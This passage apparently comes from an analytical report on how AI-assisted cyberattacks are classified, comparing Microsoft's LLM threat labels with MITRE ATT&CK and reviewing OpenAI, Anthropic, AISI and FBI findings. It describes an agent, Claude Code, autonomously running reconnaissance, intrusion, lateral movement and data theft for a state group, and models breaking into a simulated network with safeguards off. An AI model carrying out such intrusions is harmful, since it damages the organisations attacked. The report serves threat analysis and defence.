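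This splits Microsoft's category of anomaly detection evasion in two. In the category's only case, Crimson Sandstorm wanted to know how to switch off antivirus software and how to delete files after a program closes. Switching off antivirus software now belongs under Defense Impairment, where the closest technique is Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). Deleting files to hide evidence belongs under Stealth, as part of Indicator Removal (T1070). Microsoft's definition of the category describes only Stealth.

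### A crosswalk from Microsoft's labels

The table gives the closest ATT&CK entries for each of Microsoft's labels. "Stated" means that MITRE's text connects the entry to this use of AI. "Inferred" means that the match is based on comparing the definitions. MITRE has published no official mapping between the two schemes.

| Microsoft's label | Closest current entries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Query Public AI Services (T1682) | Stated, with Emerald Sleet's case as an example |
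| Scripting | Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | Stated for basic scripts |
| | Develop Capabilities (T1587) | Stated for malicious scripts |
| Development | Develop Capabilities (T1587) | Stated for malicious code |
| | Its sub-technique Malware (T1587.001) | Inferred |
| Social engineering | Written Content (T1683.001) | Stated for phishing lures and translation |
| Vulnerability research | Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | Stated |
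| | Vulnerabilities (T1588.006), for known flaws | Inferred |
| | Exploits (T1587.004), for finding new flaws | Inferred |
| Payload crafting | Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | Stated |
| | Malware (T1587.001) | Inferred |
| Anomaly detection evasion | Stealth (TA0005) or Defense Impairment (TA0112) | Inferred |
| Security feature bypass | No single entry; Modify Authentication Process (T1556) for some attacks on two-factor authentication | Inferred |
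| Resource development | Develop Capabilities (T1587) for tools; no clear match for planning operations | Inferred |
| Operational commands (not in appendix) | No single entry; several tactics, including Privilege Escalation and Stealth | Inferred |
| Technical translation (not in appendix) | Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007), as a general entry | Inferred |

ATT&CK separates two activities that Microsoft combined under vulnerability research. MITRE places looking up a known flaw in a public database under the sub-technique Vulnerabilities, and discovering a flaw while building an exploit under the sub-technique Exploits. Emerald Sleet's questions about Follina fit under Vulnerabilities.

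Microsoft's "resource development" category has the same name as an ATT&CK tactic but a narrower scope. The tactic covers everything an attacker acquires or builds in preparation, including servers, domains and fake accounts. Microsoft's category was only about tools and planning, so treating the two as equivalent would attribute many activities to a group that nobody had reported it doing.

Translating labels about evasion and commands carries a similar risk. Techniques under Stealth and Defense Impairment describe what an attacker does to a system, while Microsoft reported what attackers asked a chatbot. Crimson Sandstorm asked about antivirus software, which shows an interest in disabling it. Listing the group under Disable or Modify Tools on that basis alone would record an attack that nobody had observed. T1588.007 is the safer choice, though less specific.

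### What defenders can see

The new entries give organisations very little help in detecting these activities. On the pages for both T1682 and T1683, MITRE says that much of the activity "takes place outside the visibility of the target organization".

For example, when Emerald Sleet asked for a list of experts, the request and the answer travelled between the group's own computer and OpenAI, without passing through the experts' networks. The experts' employers could at best see what came afterwards, such as an invitation to a fake workshop. MITRE therefore advises defenders to concentrate on related stages of an attack, such as the attempt to gain access.

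MITRE's advice on prevention is equally general, and is sensible for phishing with or without AI. Ordinary security controls can't easily stop behaviour that happens outside the organisation, so MITRE suggests defences that don't rely on "atomic indicators", meaning single clues such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint.

The entries are more useful for describing attacks than for catching them. A team that has read about Kimsuky's use of LLMs can plan for better-researched and better-written emails, and it can compare different companies' reports if those reports use the same IDs. But the team can't use the entries to determine whether a particular email came from a model.

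The company that runs the model, by contrast, can see the requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used ATT&CK to sort misuse that Anthropic investigated on its own service. The analysis covered 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026).

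Even a provider cannot see how an attacker uses a model downloaded to private machines. On its own service, it still has to distinguish Kimsuky from a journalist who wants the same list of experts.

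## How the categories fared in later threat reports

OpenAI used Microsoft's categories in its own threat reports. In October 2024 it published three case studies of hacking groups whose accounts it had banned, each with a table that matches the group's requests to categories. The column of categories is headed "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", which is a little misleading, since MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, had not adopted any of them. Of the three case studies, only OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) explains that Microsoft had proposed the categories.

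SweetSpecter, a group that OpenAI suspects is based in China, had emailed malware to some OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails. When its investigators analysed the infrastructure behind them, they found ChatGPT accounts that were also using it. The other two case studies are about groups linked to Iran. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) covers a group known for attacking industrial controllers in water systems, and OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024) covers one that was developing Android spyware.

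Three rows, slightly shortened, give an idea of the format:

| Group | Activity | Label |
|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter | Asking for variations of a job recruitment message | LLM-supported social engineering |
| STORM-0817 | Asking for help with Android malware and the servers that control it | LLM-aided development |
| CyberAv3ngers | Asking how to access user passwords in macOS | LLM-assisted post compromise activity |

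In February 2024 Microsoft defined LLM-aided development but published no case of it. STORM-0817's spyware, which could collect contacts, call logs, screenshots and locations, was a clear case, though OpenAI called it relatively rudimentary. OpenAI's own post-compromise label is easier to understand than Microsoft's "LLM-refined operational command techniques", which covers much the same activity but which Microsoft never defined.

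### New uses and new labels

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) applied the format to fake job applications. The people behind them behaved like the North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs abroad under false identities, though OpenAI could not determine who or where they were. It classed their mass-produced résumés and interview answers as social engineering, advice on making a company laptop appear to be in the right country as anomaly detection evasion, and tools that keep a computer awake as development. The categories fit this scheme fairly well because it depends on deceiving people and avoiding notice.

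The same report added two labels for accounts linked to the Chinese groups Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda: "LLM Guided Infrastructure Profiling" and "LLM-Advised Strategic Planning". The next edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in October 2025, kept the tables for two of its three hacking cases and linked one of them to Microsoft's 2024 post. The third case, about Korean-language operators, has a bulleted list instead.

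The eight tables contain 58 rows. The count below treats small changes of wording, such as "LLM-Assisted Social Engineering", as the same label.

| Label | October 2024 | June 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Scripting | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Vulnerability research | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Social engineering | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Development | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Anomaly detection evasion | 2 | 3 | 2 |
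| Payload crafting | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Security feature bypass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource development | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-compromise activity (new) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure profiling (new) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategic planning (new) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Rows** | **32** | **17** | **9** |

Reconnaissance drops from 12 rows in October 2024 to one in the June and October 2025 reports combined, but the tables don't show that attackers had moved on from looking things up to building things. The accounts linked to Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda looked up US Special Operations Command, satellite communications and the locations of ground stations, much as Forest Blizzard had done. OpenAI labelled none of the group's rows "reconnaissance", and put questions about government identity checks and telecoms infrastructure under "strategic planning".

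The development label has the same problem. OpenAI titled one of its October 2025 cases "Russian-speaking malware tooling development", but the table for that case doesn't use the label. The rows are also examples OpenAI chose, and they can overlap. Two of the six rows for ScopeCreep, a malware campaign by a Russian-speaking developer, describe the same request about antivirus exclusions.

Two of the four categories that had no cases in February 2024 have some in these tables. The other two still have none, but this again seems to reflect how the cases were labelled. The work linked to Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda included browser automation designed to get past login mechanisms, and the Russian-speaking developer from October 2025 looked for ways around Windows security warnings. Both fit Microsoft's definition of security feature bypass.

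One of the new labels changed meaning within four months. In June 2025, "infrastructure profiling" meant extracting addresses and host names from text about a network. In October, OpenAI used it for building and refining an attacker's own servers and tunnels, which Microsoft would probably have called resource development. Analysts already had a lot of discretion because Microsoft's original labels overlapped, and OpenAI's additions gave them more.

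OpenAI had less occasion to use the labels in its 2026 reports. The case studies listed in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly about scams and influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of accounts, neither of which OpenAI had banned for hacking.

### Microsoft's switch to stages of attack

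*AI as tradecraft*, Microsoft's follow-up of March 2026, sorts uses of AI by stage of attack, from reconnaissance through social engineering and malware development to what attackers do with stolen data. It does not use Microsoft's own earlier labels.

Much of the report is about North Korean IT workers, so it can be compared with OpenAI's table on fake job applications. OpenAI's four rows list separate tasks, while Microsoft describes the scheme from beginning to end. A group Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet used AI to pick out the required skills from job postings and built false identities to match. It used an app called Faceswap to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to mask accents in interviews. Once hired, the workers used AI to help answer colleagues' emails and write code. Microsoft acknowledges that many honest employees use AI for the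 same things.

Sorting by stage has its own drawbacks. Microsoft gives no counts, so its report can't show which uses are common. The evidence is also weaker for the later stages. Under headings such as lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others on the network) and privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions on a system), the report lists ways AI helps attackers but names no group that used AI in those ways.

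### Anthropic's count of 832 accounts

Anthropic also avoided LLM-themed labels, using MITRE's ATT&CK IDs instead. Guru and colleagues summarized the activity of each of 832 banned accounts, extracted the techniques from each summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. The labels didn't need to mention AI because every account was using an AI model.

This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The median account used 16 of them. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, which nearly always meant malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. About 84% had some activity under Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE split in two in the next version.

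These are much better numbers than anyone could get from the 2024 profiles, but they come with several limits:

- Anthropic could count only accounts that it had caught, and it included only those with enough detail to map.
- It anonymised the accounts and did not separate state-backed groups from criminals or lone hackers. The 69% therefore can't be set beside Microsoft's five groups as a measure of how state hacking has changed.
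- The published counts don't distinguish code that someone asked for from an attack that someone carried out. More than half of the accounts appear under Impair Defenses, but that doesn't mean that more than half of them disabled a victim's security software.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Anthropic added the ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The scores are therefore a guide to what deserves attention and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

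The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of this. It also saw more accounts asking for help with work inside a network, such as listing user accounts, and fewer asking for help with phishing. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, nearly ten points above the overall mean. The scoring method may account for some of that gap, because lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities.

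### An agent that carried out the attack

The scheme's main weakness showed up in the account with the highest score, which describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group connected Claude Code to open-source tools for testing network security. Claude then ran the tools itself, interpreted the results and decided what to do next during reconnaissance, break-in, movement across the network and data theft. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

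Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. Yet its ATT&CK profile, with 30 techniques across 13 tactics, resembled those of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts had used more than 30 techniques. Across the dataset, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27).

Microsoft's categories would not have shown this difference either, because they describe what an attacker wanted done and not how much of it the model did alone. The category "LLM-informed reconnaissance" covers Emerald Sleet's request for a list of experts on North Korea, which saved somebody an afternoon of searching. It would also cover an agent that does the work of a hacking team, scanning a government network, finding a weak server and attacking it without waiting for instructions.

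Neither alternative solves this. Classifying GTG-1002 by Microsoft's stages would place its activity in most stages of the attack, as it would for a patient human team. ATT&CK had no ID for an AI agent that links techniques together or changes course on its own. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that would cut across the existing techniques and record this kind of autonomy. They reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was discussing the idea with MITRE.

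GTG-1002 may have been exceptional. In March 2026 Microsoft wrote that most malicious use of AI still involved producing text, code or media, while people controlled objectives, targeting and deployment. It had seen experiments with AI agents but no large-scale use, which it attributed to unreliability and operational risk. If most attackers use a model as an assistant, a list of tasks describes most of what they do with it.

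This was a reasonable defence in March, but an attack can be highly automated even when a person controls the targeting. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a November alert, describes a hacking tool that needs little human input after an attacker has chosen the target and set the objective. The tool is driven by whichever language model the attacker connects to it.

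### What became of the five groups

Public evidence about later AI use by the original five groups is patchy. The clearest case is Forest Blizzard (APT28). In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, linked it with moderate confidence to LAMEHUG, malware that sends written instructions to a language model and runs the commands it gets back. In 2024 Microsoft had described the group as exploring a new technology by asking about radar and basic scripts.

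LAMEHUG fits the 2024 labels badly because they all describe a person asking a model for help, while LAMEHUG is malware that queries a model itself during an attack. Microsoft's 2026 report has a separate heading for such malware and calls the efforts so far "experimental and uneven". LAMEHUG also used an openly available model from another developer, so closing Forest Blizzard's OpenAI accounts would not have stopped it.

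Microsoft's 2026 report adds no new evidence about Emerald Sleet, because it repeats the 2024 example of the Follina vulnerability. The Korean-language operators in OpenAI's October 2025 report resemble the group in some ways. OpenAI found their activity consistent with North Korean hackers, and the activity overlapped with a spear-phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. But OpenAI said it could not attribute the activity, so the case can't be counted as Emerald Sleet's.

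OpenAI's hacking case studies from October 2024, June 2025 and October 2025 are about groups other than Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon. This is weak evidence that those three groups stopped using AI, since they could have switched to other providers or to models run on their own machines.

### How the "limited, incremental" assessment stands

In October 2024, OpenAI repeated its assessment from earlier that year almost word for word, this time about CyberAv3ngers and STORM-0817. In its June and October 2025 reports, it again found no evidence that its models had given hackers novel capabilities.

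Those findings cover only what OpenAI could see. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that because attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one, as Ben Nimmo of OpenAI put it. Investigators may also see only fragments of an attacker's activity on a single service. The ScopeCreep developer, for example, used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement, then abandoned the account and opened another.

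The assessment no longer describes what the best models can do. In 2024 OpenAI relied on testers who had found that GPT-4 did poorly at building working exploits. No model completed the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. That December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

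Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The conditions favoured the model because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result measures capability and isn't evidence that a state has used either model this way, or that a group with an ordinary account could.

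Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But attackers could now work faster, more cheaply and more exhaustively.

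"Incremental" therefore still describes the methods fairly well, but it understates the effect. The FBI found that some intrusions with ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that the tool lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. A weakness that went unexploited for years becomes much more dangerous when software can look for it everywhere. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a notice of 5 December, called ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

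It is harder to say how much of this is the work of states. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and nation-states have used the tool to breach government agencies. But one of the main campaigns the FBI describes, against South Korean financial institutions, was financially motivated. The FBI also found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, so AISI's results and OpenAI's account records don't directly show what those attackers gained.
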